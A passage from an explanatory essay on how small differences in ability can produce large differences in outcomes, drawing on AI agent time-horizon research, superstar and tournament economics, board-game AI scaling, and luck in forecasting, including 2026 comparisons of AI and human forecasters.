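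These models date from 2025, and some of the results are out of date. Without written-out reasoning, none of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers in a turn. A 2026 forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports that Astra, a newer OpenAI model, does much better on other tasks that require a series of unwritten steps. It roughly estimates that Astra completes half of such tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

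### Does an AI agent have a half-life?

Real work doesn't divide neatly into steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, the *hazard rate*. If this rate is constant, the success rate falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

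The account predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The ratio is 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine of reliability should divide it by about ten again. If horizons double every seven months, agents need about two more years to add each nine at the same task length.

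Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would suggest a success rate of 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the people tested differed in ability, which can produce the same slow decline.

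Differences between tasks can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. It completes 70% of one-hour tasks. If it had a 70% chance of getting through each hour on every task, it would complete 6% of eight-hour tasks. It actually completes 22%, because nearly all the successes come from easy tasks. The agent seems to become less likely to fail as it goes on, although its chance of failing in each hour is constant within every task.

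METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports evidence that tasks of similar length differ in how likely an agent is to fail them. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to fail each of these tasks, all six attempts would have had the same result on fewer than one task in ten. Much of the failure therefore came from particular tasks that the agent could not do, rather than from bad luck spread evenly over time.

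### What repeated attempts reveal

By early 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that agents' hazard rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao replied in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard on each task is constant or rising.

His alternative uses repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds for any mix of easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If two successes at the one-hour task are instead as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours, then doubling a task's length makes it harder than doing the original twice.

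Zhao found the second pattern in METR's data. The typical frontier model was about as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an 86-minute task in the newer data, or a 79-minute task in the older data. None of the estimates he counted as formal evidence showed a falling hazard. If his estimate is right, small differences in reliability still multiply, but by less than the simple formula suggests. Halving the risk of failure at every point in a task would make the tasks a model can complete about 43% longer, rather than twice as long.

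The result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. It also disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks with measured, rather than estimated, human times. Even if the result holds, it has two possible explanations. Agents may become more error-prone as mistakes accumulate, as in the experiment with faulty histories, or the difficulty of a task for an AI may grow faster than the time a human needs for it. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task to decide between these explanations.

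### How far METR's horizons can settle the matter

The length of tasks that models can complete has grown quickly, whatever the explanation. Using the larger set of tasks it introduced in January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. If the hazard is constant, doubling every 131 days would cut the wait for each extra nine of reliability from two years to about 14 months. The new tasks also raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR corrected a further statistical mistake in March.

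The measurements are weakest for long tasks and high reliability, where they would be most informative. In May 2026, along with its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the horizon at high reliability to follow a similar trend, but Ord's figures for 99% and beyond remain untested. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier work, so longer horizons on these tasks do not by themselves show how much faster AI research will go.

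### Mistakes that someone can catch

The formula p^n holds only if a single mistake makes the whole task fail. In many tasks a worker can notice a mistake and try again, which greatly reduces the advantage of the more reliable competitor.

In one version of Kremer's model, workers inspect the product after each stage and throw it away if it is faulty. His example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the earlier work was acceptable. The most skilled workers belong at the end, because a mistake there destroys the most valuable work.

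The table compares workers who succeed at each stage 90% of the time with workers who succeed 95% of the time, for a product that needs ten stages. It shows how many stages of work each group has to do, on average, for every good product.

| When workers find a mistake | 90% workers | 95% workers | Extra work for the 90% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end, and they start again | 28.7 | 16.7 | 72% |
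| After each stage, and they start again | 18.7 | 13.4 | 39% |
| After each stage, and they redo only that stage | 11.1 | 10.5 | 6% |

If workers can redo a single stage, an edge of five percentage points saves only about 5% of the work.

Checks are rarely perfect, but improving them can raise the completion rate more than improving the reliability of each step. Suppose a check catches 90% of mistakes and the system retries those steps once. A system that is 99% reliable at each step then completes 58% of 500-step tasks instead of 0.7%, and one that is 99.5% reliable completes 77% instead of 8%. With a check that catches 99% of mistakes, the less reliable system completes 91%, more than the other system does with the poorer check.

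This calculation assumes that a second attempt's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the first one failed. Sinha and colleagues found that taking the most common of several answers only marginally lengthened the tasks their models could do, and that asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect of earlier mistakes. Deleting the earlier history helped more. Trying again also doesn't help on a task that the agent fails every time, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks.

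### Errors that do not matter, and steps that matter too much

Other mistakes need no correction because they don't affect the result. If only one error in ten matters, a system that is 99% reliable at each step performs like one that is 99.9% reliable. Over 100 steps it completes 90% of tasks, and a system that is 99.5% reliable completes 95%, so the gap between them falls from 24 percentage points to 5.

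A long job may also consist of independent parts. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could solve them in parallel. A system that is right 99% of the time solves about 990 of them, and one that is right 99.5% of the time solves about 995. A mistake on one problem doesn't affect the others, so the gap between the two systems stays at about half a percentage point however many problems there are.

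A single weak step can make an edge elsewhere almost worthless. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the first 99 each succeed 99% of the time but the last succeeds only half the time. The whole task succeeds 18% of the time. Making the first 99 steps perfect would raise that only to 50%, and if the last step is impossible, improving the others achieves nothing. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on economic development, uses weak links to help explain why the richest countries have more than fifty times the income per person of the poorest.

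AI systems may be especially prone to this problem because their abilities are uneven. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent that can write software for hours without a serious mistake may still fail a project that includes one step it handles badly. Readers of the blog post about Shockley's model pointed out that a scientist who is bad at writing can work with someone who is good at it. A firm can likewise give an agent's weakest step to a person or another system.

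## Why can rewards rise much faster than ability?

Repeated rounds and long chains of steps enlarge a small edge because the better competitor succeeds more often. Even when both competitors succeed, buyers or employers may pay the slightly better one far more. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained why in his 1981 paper "The Economics of Superstars". He observed that the best comedians and classical musicians earn much more than performers of the second rank, although most of the audience would struggle to notice more than a minor difference.

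### Two conditions for a superstar

Rosen's explanation combines two conditions (Clement, 2002, *Perfectly Competitive Superstars*). First, buyers do not accept a larger amount of a worse service as an equal substitute for a better one. For example, a series of mediocre concerts does not add up to a great one. Second, one seller can serve many buyers at little extra cost, as a singer can through recordings.

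Suppose Ann and Beth sing on the same evening. A listener values Ann's concert at $102 and Beth's at $100, but going to either costs her $80 in time and travel. She will therefore pay up to $22 for a ticket to Ann's concert and up to $20 for a ticket to Beth's.

- **Only the first condition holds.** Each singer has a hall with 500 seats, and more people want tickets than the two halls can hold. Ann earns $11,000 and Beth $10,000. An edge of 2% has become a pay gap of 10%, because the listener cannot make up for Beth's slightly weaker singing without spending another evening. But Beth still fills her hall.
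- **Only the second condition holds.** Both singers can broadcast to any number of people for almost nothing, and listeners are just as happy with 2% more of Beth's music as with Ann's. Ann can charge at most 2% more than Beth. Competition pushes both prices towards the cost of broadcasting, so neither earns much.
- **Both conditions hold.** Each listener wants one concert, and either singer can reach everyone. Even if Beth sings for nothing, listeners prefer Ann at any price below $2. With a million listeners, Ann earns almost $2 million and Beth earns nothing.

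In the last case Ann's income is the $2 difference multiplied by the size of the audience. If the audience grows to ten million, she earns almost $20 million, though she sings no better than before.

Ann also doesn't need a legal monopoly. Clement describes a later model by the economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine in which superstars emerge even under perfect competition. When copying first becomes cheaper, the pay of all performers rises at the same rate. The less efficient performers lose their place only as copying improves further, until the best one serves the whole market.

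### What television did to entertainers' pay

Rosen's theory is hard to test by comparing talent with pay, because nobody has a reliable scale for talent. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2021) studied what happened to pay when the audience suddenly grew. Before television, a successful American entertainer typically performed for a few hundred people at a time. A local station raised that number at least tenfold. Early stations had to film close to their antennas, so each new station gave entertainers in its area a larger audience.

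Koenig compared 722 local labour markets between 1940 and 1970, using census data on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. A new television station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers whose pay reached the top 1% of all American earners, from 4% to 8%. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Jobs with mid-level pay became rarer, and total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a signal, though the data are compatible with a loss anywhere between 1% and more than 20%.

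Koenig used a licensing freeze to test whether stations had opened in places where top entertainers were about to do well anyway. In 1948 the regulator discovered an error in its model of signal interference and stopped licensing new stations for four years. Top entertainers' pay showed no comparable rise in places that narrowly missed out on a station because of the freeze, and neither did top pay for doctors, engineers and managers in places that got one. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, broadcasters no longer had to film locally, and by 1970 the local effect had gone.

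The organist Korla Pandit became a local star through his show on a Los Angeles station, but he failed to win a national audience. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at the openings of shopping malls. His ability had presumably changed much less than the size of his audience.

About 60% of the people Koenig traced in the 1940 census who later became television stars were already in the top tenth of earners. This suggests that stars' pay rose because television gave them a larger audience, rather than because it rewarded a different kind of talent. The study can't show how small the stars' edge was, because it measures pay and not skill.

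### Slightly better people in charge of much larger resources

A chief executive can run a very large company, though she cannot run a thousand companies the way a singer can entertain a thousand listeners. *Assignment models* describe markets such as this one, in which people of different ability compete for positions of different importance.

Suppose one company is worth $100 billion and another $10 billion, and one manager would make either company worth 0.01% more than her rival would. Her advantage is worth $10 million to the large company and $1 million to the small one, so the large company will outbid the small one for her, and she will earn between $1 million and $10 million more than her rival. Kremer's better firms outbid others for skilled workers by the same logic, but here the manager's advantage is multiplied by the size of the company.

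With hundreds of companies and managers, the next company is nearly as large and the next manager nearly as good, which pins the price down more exactly. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, rank both from the top, so that manager number n runs company number n, and write

w′(n) = C · S(n) · T′(n).

Here w′(n) is the change in pay from one rank to the next, T′(n) is the change in talent, S(n) is the value of the company, and C measures how strongly talent affects that value. Each small step up in talent therefore raises pay by what that step is worth to the company at that rank. A manager earns what the least talented manager earns, plus the sum of these increases up to her own rank.

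Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to the 500 largest American companies in 2004. If the 250th largest could replace its chief executive for a year with the best one in the country, at no extra salary, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or $4 million for a company worth $25 billion. Yet in the same model the best executive earns more than six times as much as the one at the 250th largest company.

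The sixfold gap probably overstates what the model implies for real companies. The calculation assumes that company values follow Zipf's law exactly, so that the largest company is worth 250 times as much as the 250th. That would put the largest company's value above $6 trillion in 2004, far more than any company was worth. With a smaller company at the top, the model would produce a smaller pay gap.

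Gabaix and Landier inferred the 0.016% difference in talent from pay and company values rather than measuring it. They assumed that companies compete freely for talent and pay what it is worth. Under those conditions, a tiny difference in talent would be enough to explain the pay gap. If executives also use their influence over the board to raise their own pay, the difference in talent could be smaller still.

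The model makes predictions that other data can test. A company ten times as large as another should pay its chief executive only about twice as much, but if all large companies grow tenfold, their chief executives' pay should also grow tenfold. Between 1980 and 2003 the value of large American companies rose sixfold, and so did chief executives' pay. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that the two kept moving together after that. From 2007 to 2009 company values fell by 17% and pay by 28%, and over the next two years values rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

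The model fits earlier decades badly. American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and in Japan pay did not keep up with the rise in company values in the 1980s. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies in both cases promoted their own staff rather than competing for outsiders, so the model would not apply. They also show that if a few companies overpay, competition can spread the higher pay to the rest. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* compares industries that differ in how often they promote insiders. Where executives' skills are easier to transfer, companies more often set pay by comparison with other companies, as we would expect if they compete for talent. But the study finds no evidence that this competition explains the overall rise in pay.

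### Prizes for finishing first

Employers sometimes create large pay gaps on purpose. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day she becomes president, although her skills have not tripled. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, explained such jumps as prizes. The president's salary encourages the people below her to become good enough to win it, so it can be worth paying even if she is no more productive than before.

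In their simplest model, two workers compete for a fixed prize W₁, and the loser receives W₂. Each worker's output is the sum of her skill and luck. The worker with the higher output wins, regardless of the margin. Before the contest, each worker decides how much skill to acquire, and acquiring more takes more effort.

A little more skill changes the result only if the contest is very close. Let g(0) measure how likely the two workers' luck is to be almost equal. One more unit of skill then raises a worker's chance of winning by about g(0), which is worth g(0) · (W₁ − W₂) to her. The employer wants this gain to equal V, the value of one more unit of output, so the best gap between the prizes is

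W₁ − W₂ = V / g(0).

The more luck matters, the smaller g(0) is, and the larger the prize gap must be to keep the extra effort worthwhile. If luck follows a bell curve and typically moves the value of a worker's output by $10,000, the gap should be about $35,000.

Both workers in this model face the same costs, so they acquire the same skill, and luck alone decides who gets the extra $35,000. A large difference in reward therefore need not reflect any difference in ability. If one worker does have a small edge, her *expected* pay rises only in proportion to it. An edge of one unit raises her chance of winning by g(0). Multiplied by the prize gap of V / g(0), this adds V to her expected pay, which is what she would earn from that unit if the employer paid for output directly.

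That result depends on an employer setting the prizes to encourage the right amount of effort. A sports federation or a government awarding a contract may set the prize for other reasons. In science, credit goes largely to whoever publishes first, and no single employer sets the prize. If the prize gap is twice as large as in the formula, a small edge has twice the expected value.

Lazear and Rosen also explain why employers might accept such an arrangement. Ranking workers can be cheaper than measuring how much each one produced, and the ranking doesn't change if a supervisor undervalues everyone's work by the same amount. But a tournament also attracts weaker workers to firms full of strong ones, because the weaker workers want a chance at the larger prizes. Firms then need credentials or other ways of selecting applicants.

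### How strongly does the contest favour the better side?

The value of an edge in a contest depends on how often the stronger side wins. Economists often describe this with a *contest success function*. If the two sides have strengths x and y, the first wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r measures how much strength affects the outcome. At r = 0, both sides are equally likely to win. As r grows, the stronger side's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its lead. The formula gives these results for a side that is 2% stronger.

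| Exponent r | Chance of winning | Expected share of the prize, relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 1.02 times |
| 10 | 55% | 1.22 times |
| 100 | 88% | 7.2 times |

At r = 1, a side that is 2% stronger than its rival gets 2% more on average, even though only one side can win each time. Expected rewards rise faster than ability only when r is greater than 1, so a winner-take-all prize alone is not enough.

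Repeating a contest is one way to raise r. Suppose each point of a match follows the formula with r = 1, and whoever wins more points wins the match. For closely matched players, a match of about 157 points, roughly the length of a best-of-three tennis match, has the same effect as a single contest with r = 10. Reaching r = 100 takes almost 16,000 points.

### Computing power in board games

Researchers had an early chance to measure such an exponent in AI programs that play board games. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself and uses a neural network to search ahead when choosing moves. The models differed in size and length of training, and each played 1,024 games against every other.

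Between random and perfect play, an agent with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. Jones pointed out that a simple contest gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. Since every draw is equally likely to be the highest, a player with twice as many draws as her opponent wins two thirds of the time. This is the contest success function with r = 1. Jones wondered whether each agent might in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its computing power, but treated the similarity as a coincidence pending tests on other games.

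Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, tested the formula on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. It fitted again, with an exponent of 0.55 for training computation in both games. They calculated that Jones's results correspond to an exponent of about 1.3, somewhat higher than the simple contest suggests. The table gives the expected scores these exponents imply, counting a draw as half a win.

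| Training computation, compared with the opponent's | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| 2% more | 50.6% | 50.3% |
| Twice as much | 71% | 59% |
| Ten times as much | 95% | 78% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain why the games differed. The difference may come from the games themselves or from the design of the networks, since Jones varied their depth as well as their width. In either case, the exponents are low, so a small lead in computing power barely changed the result of a single game, and winning reliably required a large lead.

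A player could also compensate for less training by searching longer during the game. Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search.

Once agents played almost perfectly, even a large lead in computing power stopped helping. Jones's best agents matched a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards of up to nine by nine. The largest Connect Four agents came within ten rating points of a perfect player, a gap at which the perfect player would score only about 51%. In the calculations by Gundlach and colleagues, the same kind of ceiling lets the developer that spends less catch up. The ceiling is further away in a more complex game, so a player with more computing power has more room to stay ahead. Each time Jones added a row and a column to the Hex board, perfect play required about seven times as much computation.

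More computing power does not always help, even when a model still falls short of perfect play. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that beyond a certain size, larger models became worse at checkers and at Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. Oware models trained with different settings achieved higher ratings, so the larger models had not reached perfect play. In both games, many different positions lead to a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions occur very often in training. The larger models became better at these late positions, which matter little to the result, and worse at early positions, which matter more.

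All these experiments used small networks and games with fixed rules. They show that the exponent can be measured and differs between contests, but the measured values do not apply to trading, research or business.

### The bidding for AI researchers

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. This is weak evidence of what Meta paid, because Altman was describing a competitor's offers. But offers anywhere near that size, like chief executives' pay, could reflect either very large differences in ability or small differences that are worth a great deal.

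The leading AI companies have small research staffs, which fits poorly with the idea that they benefit greatly from every additional good researcher. If one more capable person were worth tens of millions of dollars, a company would have good reason to hire many more people at lower salaries before paying so much for a few.

A second explanation is that the best researchers are many times as productive as their colleagues. Shockley's publication records make large differences in output plausible, but they do not show how much of those differences came from ability.

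The assignment model is a third explanation, and it requires only a small difference in ability. Much of an AI researcher's work is deciding which experiments should get scarce computing power. If she directs $5 billion worth of computing and her choices make it 1% more productive, she adds $50 million. The same judgement applied to a $5 million budget would add $50,000. Under this model, top pay should rise with the amount of computing power each researcher directs, even if researchers do not become any better.

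Finally, a company's profits may rise steeply with small gains in speed. A developer that releases a capable model a few months early can charge more for it until competitors offer something similar, and some of the customers it attracts may stay. A researcher who shortens the work by a few weeks could then be worth far more than a few weeks' salary. This explanation depends on how strongly customers favour a slightly better or earlier model. Prices for using a model of a given quality have fallen quickly, which could be because the early advantage is short-lived or because developers have found cheaper ways to run their models.

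The last two explanations can both be true, and both are consistent with modest differences in talent. A company may also pay extra for what a researcher knows about a competitor's methods, or to keep her away from other companies. We can't tell from the size of an offer which of these reasons apply. It would be better evidence to compare how teams perform with the same computing budget before and after a prominent researcher joins or leaves.

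### Where pay stays close to ability

In many occupations, pay rises roughly in proportion to ability. If one gardener works 2% faster than another, a customer can get the same result by hiring the slower one for slightly longer, so the faster one can charge only about 2% more per hour. Koenig expects superstar effects to be small or absent where one person's work can easily replace another's. Where output is also easy to count, as in sales, employers can pay for it directly. Lazear and Rosen found that paying for output suits risk-averse workers better than a tournament does, provided luck has little influence on output.

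Differences in taste also protect the second-best seller. In the example with both of Rosen's conditions, everyone agreed that Ann's concert was worth $2 more than Beth's. Suppose Ann's better singing is still worth $2 to everyone, but personal preferences also vary evenly from $20 in favour of Ann to $20 in favour of Beth. If both charge the same price, Ann attracts 55% of the audience rather than all of it. She still gains more than her 2% edge would suggest, but Beth keeps a large audience however cheaply Ann can broadcast.

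Limited capacity has a less predictable effect. A hairdresser can serve only so many customers a day, so if she is slightly better than her neighbour, she can raise her prices a little but can't take all of the neighbour's customers. A chief executive usually runs just one company, so she has even less capacity. The hairdresser's pay stays close to her neighbour's because one haircut is worth about as much as another. If a few customers would pay a thousand times as much as the rest for a slightly better haircut, the best hairdresser would work for them, and her pay would look more like the chief executive's.

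## When does luck outweigh a small edge?

Lazear and Rosen showed, with a tournament between two equally skilled workers, that a large gap in pay does not prove that the better competitor won. People who believe that small edges have large effects often combine the claim that outcomes differ greatly with the claim that the more able competitor gets the better outcome, but either can be true without the other.

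A Cato Institute review of *Success and Luck* (2016), a book by the economist Robert Frank, describes a piano competition that transformed the careers of its three prizewinners. If one or two jurors had felt slightly differently, any of the 27 other pianists might have taken a prize instead. The competition produced very unequal outcomes even though there was considerable doubt about who played best.

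### How many trials reveal an edge?

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether a price will rise or fall and is right 51% of the time in the long run. Over n independent predictions, the share she gets right typically varies by about 0.5/√n, its standard error. By a common convention, a result counts as evidence of skill if it lies at least two standard errors from what guessing would produce. Her edge of 0.01 equals two standard errors when

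2 × 0.5/√n = 0.01, so n = 10,000.

At one prediction per trading day, that takes about 40 years. A 52% forecaster needs 2,500 predictions and a 55% forecaster only 400.

After 10,000 predictions, a forecaster whose true accuracy is 51% still has only an even chance of passing the test, because her results will fall below 51% about half the time. For an 80% chance, she needs about 20,000. Comparing her with a rival whose accuracy is also unknown takes even more predictions, unless both answer the same questions and luck affects their results in much the same way.

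The test also fails if someone applies it only to winners. Among 1,000 people who guess at random 10,000 times each, about 23 will finish more than two standard errors above 50%. To an investor who looks only at the best records, those 23 will appear skilled. This is one reason skilled fund managers are hard to tell from lucky ones.

### A small role for luck in a large field

InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* describes a simulation Frank used to show how little luck it takes to keep the most skilled person from winning. Each entrant gets a random skill score and a random luck score, and the highest total wins, with skill weighted at 98% and luck at 2%. The most skilled person won only 22% of the time with 1,000 entrants and 6% with 100,000.

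The number of entrants matters because a large field contains many people who are almost as good as the best. Suppose skill and luck scores are both spread evenly between 0 and 100. About 20 of the 1,000 entrants then have a skill score above 98, and luck can add up to two points to each total, which is enough to reorder them. On average, the winner would have a skill score of 99.7 and a luck score of 86, while the most skilled entrant would have a skill score of 99.9. An employer who hires the winner therefore loses almost nothing, but the most skilled entrant may lose the whole prize.

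A 2% role for luck is decisive only where many competitors are closely matched at the top of the field. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve with the same spread, the most skilled of 1,000 entrants is usually well ahead of the second, and would win about 96% of the time with luck still weighted at 2%.

### When extreme results are weak evidence of ability

The winner in Frank's simulation is very able, but Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that a winner need not be. Noise and self-reinforcing success make results unpredictable and can make the most extreme results less informative about ability than moderately good ones.

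Suppose people's ability averages zero, with a standard deviation of one point. Half of them work in steady jobs, where luck has a standard deviation of half a point, and the other half work in volatile jobs, where luck has a standard deviation of three points. A person's result is her ability plus her luck. An observer sees the result but doesn't know which kind of job produced it.

| Result | Chance that the job is volatile | Average ability of people with this result |
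|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 59% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.43 |

People who score 2 are more able on average than people who score 4, because hardly anyone in a steady job can score 4. An employer who knew which kind of job each candidate had held could avoid the mistake of preferring those who scored 4, since a higher score always indicates higher ability among people in the same kind of job.

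*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge commercial hit, can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who regularly makes extreme predictions will catch more of the rare hits than a careful forecaster, but will be wrong more often about everything else. Repeated selection doesn't always solve the problem. In the model in *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens), the average skill of the survivors can rise through the early rounds and then fall.

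### Why luck matters more as skills converge

If everyone in a field improves but the gaps between them shrink, luck decides more of the results, even though the competitors are better than ever. Suppose skill and luck both follow bell curves, and two people drawn at random from the field compete once. The more skilled one wins with probability

1/2 + arctan(s/l)/π,

where s is the standard deviation of skill across the field and l is the standard deviation of luck in each competitor's result.

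| Spread of skill, relative to luck | Share of the variation in results due to skill | Chance that the more skilled competitor wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 90% | 90% |
| Equal | 50% | 75% |
| One third | 10% | 60% |
| One tenth | 1% | 53% |

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to give teams nearly equal talent, because few people would watch a sport whose results they could predict.

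Selection also narrows the gaps between competitors. According to *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, a paper on expertise, height correlates little with performance among professional basketball players, and sometimes negatively. Height still matters a great deal for becoming a professional, but nearly all professionals are tall, so other qualities separate them. *Why the Tails Come Apart* gives a similar example from tennis. The best players serve very fast, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. A small edge on one measure is therefore a poor guide to who will win among competitors selected for that measure.

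### Eight versions of the same music market

In real life, each song, book or company has only one history, so nobody can see what would have happened with different luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this problem in their Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, by running the same market eight times in parallel.

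The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the songs began with zero downloads. The researchers ran two experiments with this design, each with about 700 people per world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

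The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, so popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

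Social influence therefore made success more unequal and harder to predict from quality. Rosen's theory of superstars explains large gaps in success by assuming that buyers know who is better. Salganik and colleagues concluded that this explanation is incomplete, because some of the inequality in their markets came from participants following one another.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each. The second experiment changed both the layout and the order of the songs, and 74% of its participants were female, compared with 36% in the first. The researchers doubted that this difference had much effect, and a later run with 2,930 people from a different population gave similar results. The researchers also expected influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising, critics and friends add to it.

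### Is there a ceiling on forecasting?

Luck also limits how much anyone can gain from being better. If part of an outcome is unpredictable, even a perfect forecaster will make mistakes, and forecasters who are already nearly as accurate have little left to gain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

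They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, which they attribute to the limited speed of human thought, but they believe that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. In many other tasks, they argue, events have a large "irreducible error", and people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience and poor calibration (giving probabilities that are too high or too low on average).

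The Brier score makes the idea of irreducible error precise. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know. A perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22. The perfect forecaster's advantage is only 0.01, and it would take about 340 such questions for that difference to reach two standard errors.

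A difference that small can still be worth a lot. If a prediction market charges 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens, a buyer who knows the true chance is 70% expects a 17% profit on each purchase. People may therefore score close to the limit on a scoring rule and still leave a large profit to someone slightly better.

Daniel Reeves and Scott Alexander disagree about how close people are to the limit. Reeves, who argues that they are near it, cites a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for films' box office receipts. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the baseline makes the gain look small. Adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was playing at home improved its predictions by 0.8 percentage points. The market added another 0.4 points,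 half as much as the records did. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

He had earlier called the Narayanan and Kapoor prediction a good test case in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). He had found no decisive refutation, but expected to see within a year or two whether AI levels off near the standard of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, or continues past it.

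### AI against human forecasters in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI systems with a team of ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the best AI team has scored against them. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
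|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap between the professionals and the AI systems has nearly closed, but the latest results don't establish who is ahead. If the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 93% of the time. This implies a standard error of roughly three points, so either group could actually be ahead by as much as six. The individual rankings favour the professionals slightly more, since four of the ten beat every AI system.

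Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI had its first outright win in the Metaculus Cup, a separate seasonal contest, on 5 September 2026. AI systems also came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of such a win at 15%. One developer in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours, and it beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

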